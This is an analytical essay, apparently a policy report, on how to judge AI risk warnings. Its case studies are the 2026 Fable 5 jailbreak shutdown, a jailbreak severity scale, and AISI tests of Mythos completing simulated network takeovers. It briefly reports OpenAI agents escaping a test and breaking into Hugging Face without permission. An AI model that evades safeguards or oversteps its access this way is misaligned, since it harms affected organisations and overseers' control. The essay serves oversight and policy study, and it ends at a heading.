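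Officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Sacks, whose account appears in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the administration then imposed export controls "reluctantly". Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last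 resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. In the letter lifting the controls, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government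 on future releases and report malicious activity. The passage quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* contains no verdict on the original warning. Lifting the controls doesn't show whether the warning was correct either, since the government would have done so if Anthropic had removed a real danger or if officials had decided there wasn't one.

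Anthropic's main defence is that the jailbreak gave people nothing new. It tested less capable models and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight in all, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. Anthropic is the only source for these results, for the 99 per cent figure, and for the statement that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's description of the finding also changed. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its account of 30 June mentioned the exploit code.

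Two outside experts partly support Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, said the report showed Fable finding bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", according to GeekWire. Both were judging Amazon's report, and neither claimed to have repeated Anthropic's comparison with other models.

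The government has published less than Anthropic has. A person familiar with the matter told the news site Semafor that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Nolan's summary of Semafor's reporting gives a different allegation, that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

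### The claim

A claim is precise enough to judge if someone could have listed beforehand which events would make it true and which would make it false. Many public warnings fail this test. In October, for instance, Britain's AI minister forecast a major cyberattack like Australia's healthcare breach. If he meant any major attack on a public service, the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions six weeks later made his warning a hit. But a developer's own agents carried out the Australian breach without permission, and nobody has said that of the British attack. If he meant an attack of that kind, his warning had not yet come true.

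The Fable 5 warning contained several claims. One was that the jailbreak existed, which nobody disputes. Another was that it gave attackers an advantage they could not get elsewhere. Sacks went further and described a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to CyberScoop, officials also feared that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Jassy's remark about all frontier models was a separate, much broader warning.

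These claims also came from different people. Amazon reported a jailbreak and what the model produced, and officials concluded that Fable 5 had to go offline. If the officials were wrong, it would be unfair to count that as a false alarm by Amazon's researchers.

### The deadline

A warning with no deadline can never be counted as a false alarm, because the event could still happen and make it a hit. The Five Eyes agencies said in June that the danger was "months" away. A critic might call them wrong in December, but a defender could still argue the following June that more months remained. Anyone scoring the warning has to choose an end date, such as twelve months after it was issued, and leave it unscored until then unless the event happens first.

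Even a stated deadline can be unclear. The "by 2028" in the NCSC's ransomware forecast could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, and an attack in March 2028 would count only under the second reading.

Capability warnings are easier to judge because they are about the present. Amazon's claim that a jailbreak worked could be tested the same day. Judging the fear that an enemy would use it required a deadline, and no official gave one in public.

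### The baseline and the severity scale

How dangerous a model seems depends on what it is compared with. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken Fable 5 had produced with what people could already get from other public models. The government compared Mythos, the model behind Fable 5's safeguards, with its rivals. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Both comparisons can be correct, since Mythos may be far better at hacking than any other model while the part of its ability that got past the safeguards was ordinary.

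The important question, then, is whether a small leak makes a large one more likely. Sacks argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be anything but serious. That would be true if the technique, or a simple variation on it, unlocked the weapon. Anthropic said that it didn't, and that as of 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour. The government has published nothing to contradict this.

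With no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is, each side could choose the comparison that suited it. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things and adds up the scores:

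| What the assessor scores | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up the work even of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
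| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the finding rates CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for example, when no fix is likely soon or when the model has revealed a severe flaw in widely used software. In one published example, reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4. A textbook example of a common database attack rates CJS-0.

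Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have helped an attacker a great deal. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour would rate CJS-0. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without a date.

The scale therefore defines the baseline fairly exactly. It also makes the claim somewhat clearer, since "CJS-3" is more precise than "serious". Ease of weaponisation and discoverability affect how soon harm might come, but they don't set a deadline, and the scale doesn't address the counterfactual. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding showed no capability gain and would rate CJS-0.

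That result shows both the scale's usefulness and a weakness. An assessor compares each jailbreak with what is already available, and that baseline keeps rising. Suppose five models come out in a row, each slightly better at hacking than the last. Each jailbreak might score close to zero against the previous model, even if the fifth model is much more dangerous than anything that existed before the first. An assessor could avoid this by adding a second rating against a fixed date, such as the start of the year. The scale's origin is another reason for caution, because the company whose model was at issue led the drafting just after a costly dispute, and the draft gives the most weight to the point on which the company says it was right.

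### The counterfactual, and the case coded five ways

Without the June order, Anthropic might still have fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak, which it already knew about from Amazon. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, the shutdown "would have never happened". Measuring the order's effect therefore means comparing the 18 days Fable 5 was offline with however long the jailbreak would otherwise have stayed open, and nobody can say what attackers would have done in that time.

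With the four questions answered in different ways, the same events give different results:

| Claim | Baseline | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a way past a Fable 5 safeguard | The safeguard working as intended | Hit | Anthropic, Amazon and the government agree |
| It gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere | Other public models in June 2026 | False alarm | Anthropic's tests; nobody has published a repeat |
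| It unlocked Mythos-level hacking | Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards | False alarm, on what is public | Anthropic, and outside experts who thought the output mild; the government disagrees but has not shown why |
| Enemies would have used it to do serious harm | Fable 5 online without the order | Undetermined | Only an unconfirmed suspicion |
| All frontier models have worrying hacking abilities | Ordinary hacking tools | Probably a hit | Anthropic's tests of other models; OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July |

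Anthropic's tests count against the second claim and for the last. If eight other models can write the same exploit code, Fable 5 wasn't special, but Jassy had some reason to worry about the whole industry. (How much reason depends on how useful that code would be to an attacker, and Anthropic calls the work routine and defensive.)

Whether a warning was true is a separate question from whether the government responded wisely. A government can overreact to a true warning, and it can be right to act on one that turns out to be false if the evidence was strong at the time and the possible harm was large. An excessive response is therefore not a reason to record a warning as false.

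### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A successful warning can look just like a false one, because in both cases the disaster doesn't happen. The year 2000 computer problem is a well-known example. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer could read "00" as 1900. In the 1990s experts warned that payroll, banking, power and transport systems might fail at the turn of the century. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had never been real. The outcome doesn't show who was right, because we would expect few failures in either case.

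Tests and early failures showed that the alarm had some basis. While fixing their systems, engineers set clocks forward on test machines and saw programs fail. Faults also appeared in ordinary use in the late 1990s, when shop tills could not handle credit cards that expired in 2000. But many faults would only have caused a wrong date on a letter, so counting every fault overstates the danger. The danger depended on how many faults would have stopped something important and how quickly someone could have repaired them.

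The sceptics' best evidence comes from countries that prepared less. Italy and Russia, for example, started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, yet they also had little trouble. This is strong evidence against the most dramatic forecasts, but weaker evidence that the repairs achieved nothing, because such countries often depended less on computers, and they used software that foreign suppliers had already fixed. A fairer comparison would be between organisations that had the same equipment and depended on it equally, where only some made repairs.

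A few Y2K faults also went unrepaired. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women in 2000 and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in screening for Down's syndrome. Failures like this show some of the harm unrepaired faults could do, but they probably understate it, because most organisations fixed their most important systems first.

On this evidence, the experts who said many systems would fail without repairs were right, and the repairs prevented real harm. Those who predicted a general collapse were probably wrong, since even poorly prepared countries did not come close to one. Recording "the year 2000 warning" as a single claim can't capture both results.

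The same methods would work for AI warnings. Suppose an agency warns 1,000 hospitals to fix a weakness that AI-assisted attackers are likely to exploit. Within a month 900 fix it and 100 don't. Over the next year attackers get into 9 of the 900 (1 per cent) and 20 of the 100 (20 per cent). If the hospitals that fixed the weakness would otherwise have been broken into at the same 20 per cent rate, they would have had 180 break-ins, so the warning prevented about 171. If attackers had got into 1 per cent of both groups, the repairs would have made no visible difference. A real calculation would be harder, because hospitals that ignore a warning probably neglect other security too. An analyst would need to compare hospitals whose security was similar before the warning.

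Britain's pilot schemes for repairing government systems have produced some of the other kind of evidence, faults that people find while fixing things. To estimate how many attacks were prevented, an analyst would need to know how many of the faults an attacker could have reached and used.

### Three kinds of miss

The clearest kind of miss, an event that nobody warned of, is also the hardest to count. A record made up only of warnings contains no such events, so someone has to compile an independent list of incidents and then search for earlier warnings of each. That search has to go by when each incident happened rather than when it became public. The Five Eyes agencies, one of them Australian, gave their warning four days after the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not learn of the intrusion until September. Comparing only the dates when the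 warning and the intrusion became public would wrongly credit the agencies with predicting it.

In other cases a warning existed but was too vague. Three weeks after the Five Eyes statement, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a cyberattack by AI, as the agencies had forecast, but their advice gave readers no reason to expect that a developer's own agents would escape from a test. A reasonable standard is whether a competent recipient, reading the warning before the event, would have known to do something specific that could have prevented or limited it. By that standard the Hugging Face intrusion was a miss. Without such a standard, an agency could avoid all misses by issuing a vague warning every year.

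In the remaining kind of case, someone had the right information, but it never reached an official who could act. For example, OpenAI detected the Tumbler Ridge account but did not report it to the police. Recording that case as only a hit or only a miss would hide where the failure occurred.

The Fable 5 warning could easily have ended the same way. According to Herrera and Nolan, it reached the Treasury secretary because Jassy happened to have a call with the White House about another subject. Most researchers who find a jailbreak have no such contact with the White House. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that most AI laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. Since the June order, Anthropic has let anyone submit Fable 5 jailbreaks without signing a confidentiality agreement, but only those that concern cyberattacks,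 so a researcher who got the model to help with a biological weapon could not use that channel.

### Rules for a fair record

A record of AI warnings that both Anthropic and the White House could accept would need rules that its keepers fix before they know how each warning turns out. The cases above suggest these:

1. Copy the warning word for word when it is issued, with the date, the sender and the recipient. Paraphrases drift, as the two versions of the Chinese-access suspicion show.
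2. Give each claim its own entry and attach it to the person who made it. Jassy's report of a jailbreak, his worry about all frontier models and the officials' fear of foreign attackers would be separate entries.
3. Write down which events would make the claim true. If a keeper can't do this, the entry is "too vague to score", and it can't later become a hit.
4. Set a deadline. Use the warner's if there is one, and otherwise a standard period such as twelve months, marked as the keeper's choice.
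5. State the baseline and its date, and don't update it afterwards. For a jailbreak, this means the tools that were public on the day of the report.
6. Record what people did in response and when. If the harm then doesn't occur, enter "prevented" only where there is evidence such as serious faults found during repairs or worse outcomes among those who did nothing. Otherwise enter "undetermined".
7. List incidents separately from warnings, with the date of each event and the date on which each organisation learned of it.
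8. For every miss, note whether the failure was in detecting the danger, in describing it or in getting the warning to an official.
9. Note who vouches for each fact. A test that only the developer has run can support a provisional entry, which changes if someone else repeats the test and gets a different result.
10. Have at least two people score each entry independently, neither of them employed by the sender or the recipient, and publish their disagreements.

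Under these rules many entries would stay undetermined, sometimes for years. That is inconvenient for anyone who wants a single figure, but forcing those entries into a category would be worse. Suppose a record holds 20 warnings: 6 hits, 5 false alarms and 9 undetermined. The share that were false could be anywhere from 25 per cent, if all nine were hits, to 70 per cent, if none were. An official who hears that "most AI warnings turn out to be false", or that few do, should ask how the undetermined warnings were counted.

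## Why officials believe or discount a warning

Officials usually have to decide whether to believe a warning long before anyone can tell if it was right. If they can't check the facts themselves, they judge the sender. Credibility is the weight a reasonable official should give a warning because of who sends it and how, while trust is the weight the official actually gives it. The two can differ, as when a minister trusts an old colleague who is guessing and ignores a stranger who has run the tests.

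Meyer's research on warnings of conflict, from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, shows that a warning can persuade officials for reasons that have little to do with whether it is right. The most effective warners tended to have a good record, to have met the decision-makers before, to understand their agendas and "hot-buttons", to share their political outlook, and to be willing to take professional risks. A good record is a reason to believe someone, and so, within limits, is a willingness to take risks, but a shared political outlook is no evidence that a war is coming. In one of the most successful warnings, the warner was more persuasive for pointing out that evangelical Christians at home would care about the conflict and that the government might lose votes over it, though neither made the conflict more likely to escalate.

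### True signals among false ones

In 1941 American intelligence could read Japanese codes and could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the country. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) explains this by separating signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the real danger, and noise is evidence that points somewhere else or nowhere. For example, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu where each warship lay in the harbour, but it also collected shipping reports from other ports, so the request looked like ordinary spying. Other evidence pointed to attacks in South-East Asia, some of it correctly.

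Investigators could pick out the signals after the attack because, unlike the officials who read the same reports beforehand, they knew what to look for. Likewise, if a developer's logs hold a hundred strange episodes for every one that matters, investigators will find that one after an AI disaster and ask why nobody acted on it.

The absence of a signal can itself be informative. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) reanalyzed the Pearl Harbor evidence with Bayesian methods, which update a probability as each new piece of evidence arrives. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misread at the time. Any particular attack was still fairly improbable, but they argue that even a low probability might have been worth reporting to decision-makers because the stakes were so high.

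### Warning as a judgment

Cynthia Grabo worked on warning for American intelligence for about thirty years and wrote a classified textbook on it in the early 1970s. The public version, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), argues that nobody can produce a warning by counting indicators, the steps an enemy is likely to take before attacking. A few facts have sometimes convinced the right people, while long, well-documented lists have convinced nobody. Grabo compared the process to a trial, where a jury may acquit despite a mass of evidence because the witnesses disagree or the defendant has no clear motive.

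Grabo's main example is China's entry into the Korean War. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that their forces would enter Korea if American and UN troops crossed the 38th parallel. American forces detected Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October. By 15 November an interagency committee had issued what Grabo calls a substantial warning of major intervention, though it could have been clearer. Nobody ordered the allied advance to stop, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. Officials had the facts and a judgment based on them, but General MacArthur, who commanded the troops, was not convinced. The warning therefore failed by Grabo's standard, because the purpose of a warning is to produce a conviction that leads to action.

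She also thought that officials could demand too much proof. Nobody can prove in advance that a government will attack, since it may not have decided yet and can change its mind. The same problem affects forecasts about what hackers will do with an AI model, but it affects warnings about what the model can do much less, because someone can test the model. Officials can reasonably ask for proof of a capability if there is time to run the test.

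Grabo's advice on expert disagreement is harder to use. She wrote that the most accurate judgments in crises had often come from a minority of analysts within each agency, and that adding more people tended to weaken the judgment. She had spent her career among those analysts and knew their successes well, but she did not count the minorities who were wrong. There must have been many, since any majority that was right may have had dissenters too. Her evidence supports giving experienced dissenters a hearing, but it doesn't show that an official should expect them to be right.

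Officials' trust in warnings can also change for reasons other than the evidence. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 surprised many American officials, although intelligence agencies had recorded a massive build-up of troops. Some of the most surprised officials then became the most worried that the Soviet Union would invade Romania next, even though there was almost no sign of a build-up on the Romanian border. Grabo thought that warnings about Czechoslovakia, where the evidence was good, would have been much firmer if officials had been as ready to believe an invasion was coming.

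### Why the failures recur

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising intelligence agencies would not prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms wear off, and leaders "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". Remedies can also cause new errors. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, officials made the opposite mistake and disregarded warning signs because analysts had concluded in their finished reports that war was unlikely. A rule favouring either kind of evidence would have helped in one crisis and done harm in the other.

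(In 1973 Israel's chief of staff also had less influence because an attack he had thought likely in May had not come.)

Betts repeats a story about a Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him with predictions of war and he denied them, and he boasted that he had been wrong only twice. By that count he was right in almost every year, but his forecasts were useless to an official who wanted to know about the two world wars. A good record therefore raises a sender's credibility only if it includes some cases where the sender could easily have been wrong.

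Betts's pessimistic conclusion has lasted. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) takes from Betts's work the paradox that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always available before a major one. Officials can't prevent every failure, but some are avoidable, and officials can make failures less frequent, for instance by deciding beforehand what evidence would be enough to act on.

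### What persuades, and a checklist for neglected experts

In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) asked why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings of war and ignore others. Another of their chapters, *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, divides a warning's content into claims about knowledge (what is happening), relevance (why it matters to the recipient) and action (what to do). An official can accept one and reject another. For example, a minister might agree that a model can find software flaws but doubt that this matters to a hospital or that the government should restrict the model.

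They also distinguish between warnings from diplomats and analysts inside government and warnings from campaigners and journalists outside it. Outsiders face a particular difficulty, according to Meyer, because decision-makers receive warnings all the time, often with a request for money, and learn to look for the interest behind each one. Decision-makers also compare a new danger with one they remember. European officials planned for Covid-19 as if it were influenza, and many in Britain remembered being criticised for overreacting to the mild swine flu of 2009. Leaders in many Asian countries remembered more dangerous viruses.

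*Warnings* (2017), by former White House security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, examines seven disasters that happened after decision-makers ignored warnings from experts with good data. Clarke and Eddy used these cases to build a checklist to help decision-makers notice experts they would otherwise ignore. They called it the "Cassandra Coefficient", after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed. It covers the warning, the people who must act on it, the expert and the critics. An official using it would ask, among other things, whether people reject the danger only because it has never happened before, whether the expert relies on data, and whether the critics have something to lose if the expert is right.

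These are sensible questions, but they are based on warnings already known to have come true. Even if all seven experts were technically skilled, relied on data and annoyed their superiors, those traits help an official judge a warning only if experts who were wrong had them less often. Seven successes can't show whether they did. A fair test would apply the checklist to a large set of old warnings without telling the assessors how the warnings turned out. Until someone does this, the checklist is best used to decide which warnings deserve a second look, and a high score should not count as evidence that the danger is real.

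### Senders with something to gain

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Such a message should change a listener's mind only to the extent that the sender would have been less likely to send it if it were false. A shopkeeper who says his fish is fresh tells the customer very little, because he would say the same about old fish.

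Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous. One developer enjoys the publicity that warnings bring, so it issues them for 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 54 of the 90 harmless ones. An independent tester issues warnings for the same 9 dangerous models but only 9 harmless ones.

| Sender | Warnings about dangerous models | Warnings about harmless models | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
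| Developer that gains from publicity | 9 | 54 | 9 in 63, or 14% |
| Independent tester | 9 | 9 | 9 in 18, or 50% |

An official might put the chance of danger at 10 per cent before any warning. A warning from the developer should raise that to only 14 per cent, while an identically worded warning from the tester should raise it to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an official can judge credibility, by estimating how much more often a sender gives this warning when it is true than when it is false.

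In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be informative if the sender and the listener want roughly the same thing. As their interests diverge, the sender can convey less information.

AI developers can gain or lose by warning about their own models. A company that calls its model dangerously powerful also tells customers and investors that it is powerful, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. But a warning can also bring delays, restrictions and lawsuits. Officials should look at what the company does as well as what it says. If it issues a warning but still releases the model on schedule, it has given up little. Officials should judge reassurances the same way, because a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to call it safe whether or not it is.

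Employees usually have more to lose by giving a warning, including their jobs and sometimes valuable shares, so they are less likely to be doing it for publicity. They can still be mistaken, or be using the press to win an argument inside the company. They also risk less if they warn anonymously.

AI developers gain when a government restricts a rival's model, but they are also among the few organisations able to find its faults. Amazon, whose report prompted the June order against Fable 5, was both a rival developer and a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to judge. Officials don't need to judge a rival's motives if others can reproduce what it reports, as they could with Amazon's findings.

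Even a public agency with nothing to sell can have a reason not to report exactly what it knows. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a study prompted by the World Health Organization's pandemic alerts, models an agency that learns of dangers early and must persuade others to prepare. The agency needs people to respond now, but it also needs to protect its reputation so that they will respond next time, and these aims can conflict.

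### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news. It released a small version first, then larger ones in stages. Some AI researchers thought this was a wise precaution and others dismissed it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI had released the full model by November, as the student news site RubicOnline (2026) recalled, and no flood of machine-written disinformation followed.

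When a developer says a model is too dangerous to release, people remember GPT-2, much as British health officials remembered swine flu. But GPT-2 is a poor guide to whether such a warning is true. OpenAI warned of possible misuse and said it was not sure that withholding the model was right. The lack of a disaster shows that the danger was small or slow to arrive, not that OpenAI invented it. Still, the warning deserved only modest weight at the time. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell, so it gave up little by waiting, and the announcement made it famous.

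On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and refused to release it to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* called this the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in software, including operating systems and browsers. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, an article by the American law firm Paul, Weiss, states that Anthropic informed the US government. Anthropic also gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing, a programme to repair important software before attackers could exploit it.

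The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused Anthropic of repeating a routine of "Scare, hype, release." He noted that some of the people who wrote the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had later moved to Anthropic. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued that the capability was not new. Anthropic had already said that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws. On one well-known cyber-security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1 per cent against 66.6 for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports other sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe.

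Marcus's argument about motive is a good reason to give Anthropic's own statements less weight, but it has no bearing on tests that others run. Newport's figures can be read two ways. The score rose by 16.5 points, which sounds modest, but the share of the benchmark that the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. A capability can also become dangerous gradually, so it is only mildly reassuring that a weaker form already existed. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is stronger evidence against the idea that releasing such a model leads quickly to disaster. It is weak evidence about what either model can do, and it does not rule out that both are dangerous.

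The most useful evidence came from AISI, which tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16, according to The Decoder. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

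Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* also cautioned that the test environment limited what the result could show. Success on a practice network doesn't show that the model could break into a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

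In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than its earlier models. They don't confirm the thousands of vulnerabilities, and they can't show that a public release would have caused great harm. An official in April had good reason to accept the claim about the model's abilities but remain unsure about the consequences. Scientific American reported a similar view among many security experts, who agreed that the capabilities mattered but did not all accept the most alarming claims.

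### What makes a warning more credible

A warning is more credible when the sender gives up something it would be less willing to give up if the danger were not real. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing to sell Mythos Preview to the public, and Epoch AI puts the cost of Anthropic's software-repair programme at more than $100 million. This is a stronger signal than OpenAI's delay in 2019, but an imperfect one, because the programme also introduced the model to some of the world's largest companies, which could become customers. Admissions of fault are harder to explain as publicity. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. This had no obvious benefit to OpenAI apart from avoiding worse trouble later.

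People can also put themselves at risk by giving a warning. Meyer cites Mukesh Kapila, a senior official who risked his career by speaking about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004, and Captain Brett Crozier, who lost his command after warning too many people about Covid-19 aboard his aircraft carrier. Taking such a risk is evidence that the person is sincere, but it is weaker evidence that the warning is accurate, since people have also given up their careers for false beliefs.

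Independent replication deals with both problems, because if someone else gets the same result, it doesn't matter what the original sender believed or wanted. But the replication must be a separate test. Dozens of news reports about AISI's experiment all describe the same test, so an official who reads several of them has not seen the result confirmed.

Replication requires a claim specific enough to check. Another laboratory can try to reproduce a result such as "Our model completed this 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts." "Our model found thousands of vulnerabilities" is harder to check, particularly while the flaws remain secret so that attackers can't use them. A developer can partly solve this by publishing a digital fingerprint of each report immediately, then the report itself once someone has repaired the flaw. Anyone can then confirm that the report existed on the earlier date and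 hasn't changed since.

A warning is also more credible if the sender states its uncertainty precisely. When a sender always claims to be certain, officials cannot tell the strong warnings from the weak ones. Words such as "could" and "may" don't help either, because they commit the sender to very little. If the sender gives a probability and a deadline, such as "a 30 per cent chance within twelve months", others can score a series of these forecasts.

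Admitting uncertainty can make officials trust the warner more but believe the warning less. Meyer found that many warnings were too vague or hedged to persuade anyone, and Grabo complained that editors qualified analysts' judgments until the meaning disappeared. A busy minister may stop reading at "highly uncertain", the words AISI's directors used in their November letter. The warner can avoid this by starting with the conclusion and its probability, and by explaining what would happen if the danger were real. Leaving the uncertainty out might persuade more people, but it would give them a worse basis for deciding.

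### When the tester needs permission

AISI could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview only because it had access to the model, which the public could not use. According to TechRadar, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had done their own testing. Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that Britain had since worked with the White House "to retain access" for AISI.

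The president's request can reasonably be defended. If a model can find weaknesses in American networks, American officials have reason to want to know first, and he had asked only for a delay. But a delay matters if the developer releases the model, or starts using it widely inside the company, before AISI can test it. British officials would then have to rely on the developer's word or on what American testers chose to tell them, and they could not check either, though they might well trust the Americans.

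The dispute also made it harder to interpret a developer's decision to withhold a model from testing. A developer with reassuring results normally wants an independent institute to confirm them, so if it freely chooses to withhold a model, an official has some reason to suspect a problem. Once the president has asked for the delay, companies may withhold safe and dangerous models alike, in which case British officials can infer almost nothing about a model from the missing test.

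Britain could depend less on developers' consent if it made tests a condition of selling a model there. Developers might then launch later in Britain, or not at all, and the rule would not cover models that a company uses only in its American offices. Those include models that help to build their successors, which worried AISI's directors most in November. To test those, British officials would still need the developer's permission, and probably Washington's.

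## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

Governments often worry about the cry-wolf effect, in which a false warning makes people ignore the next one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published laboratory experiments on it in 1984. Much of the later research concerns American tornado warnings, about 75 per cent of which are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). The results conflict, partly because researchers have measured different things.

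### The claim and two look-alikes

The claimed "cry-wolf effect" is that people respond less to a warning because earlier ones proved false, even when the evidence for the new one is just as good. For example, two towns might face the same storm, with the same radar image and the same siren, and be alike except that one had three false alarms last spring. The cry-wolf effect would lead fewer people to take shelter in that town.

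People who take warnings less seriously after false alarms may have reasonably concluded that the source is poor. Suppose an official thinks a new sender is equally likely to be careful, so that half its warnings are true, or careless, so that one in ten is. The first warning then has a 30 per cent chance of being true. After three false warnings in a row, the sender is probably careless, and the chance that the fourth is true drops to about 16 per cent, so the official is right to take it less seriously. But if the official already knew that the sender was careful, the three false alarms were bad luck, which happens to such a sender one time in eight. The fourth warning still has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and discounting it would be a mistake.

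Alarm fatigue comes from the number of alerts, and can set in even if every alert is true. Nurses on a ward where monitors sound all day can stop noticing the alarms. A security team that receives 500 alerts a day and has time to read 50 will miss nine-tenths of them, however much it trusts the sender. Fewer alerts or better sorting would help that team, but would not help an official who has time to read the warnings and no longer believes the sender.

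### Tornado deaths and surveys

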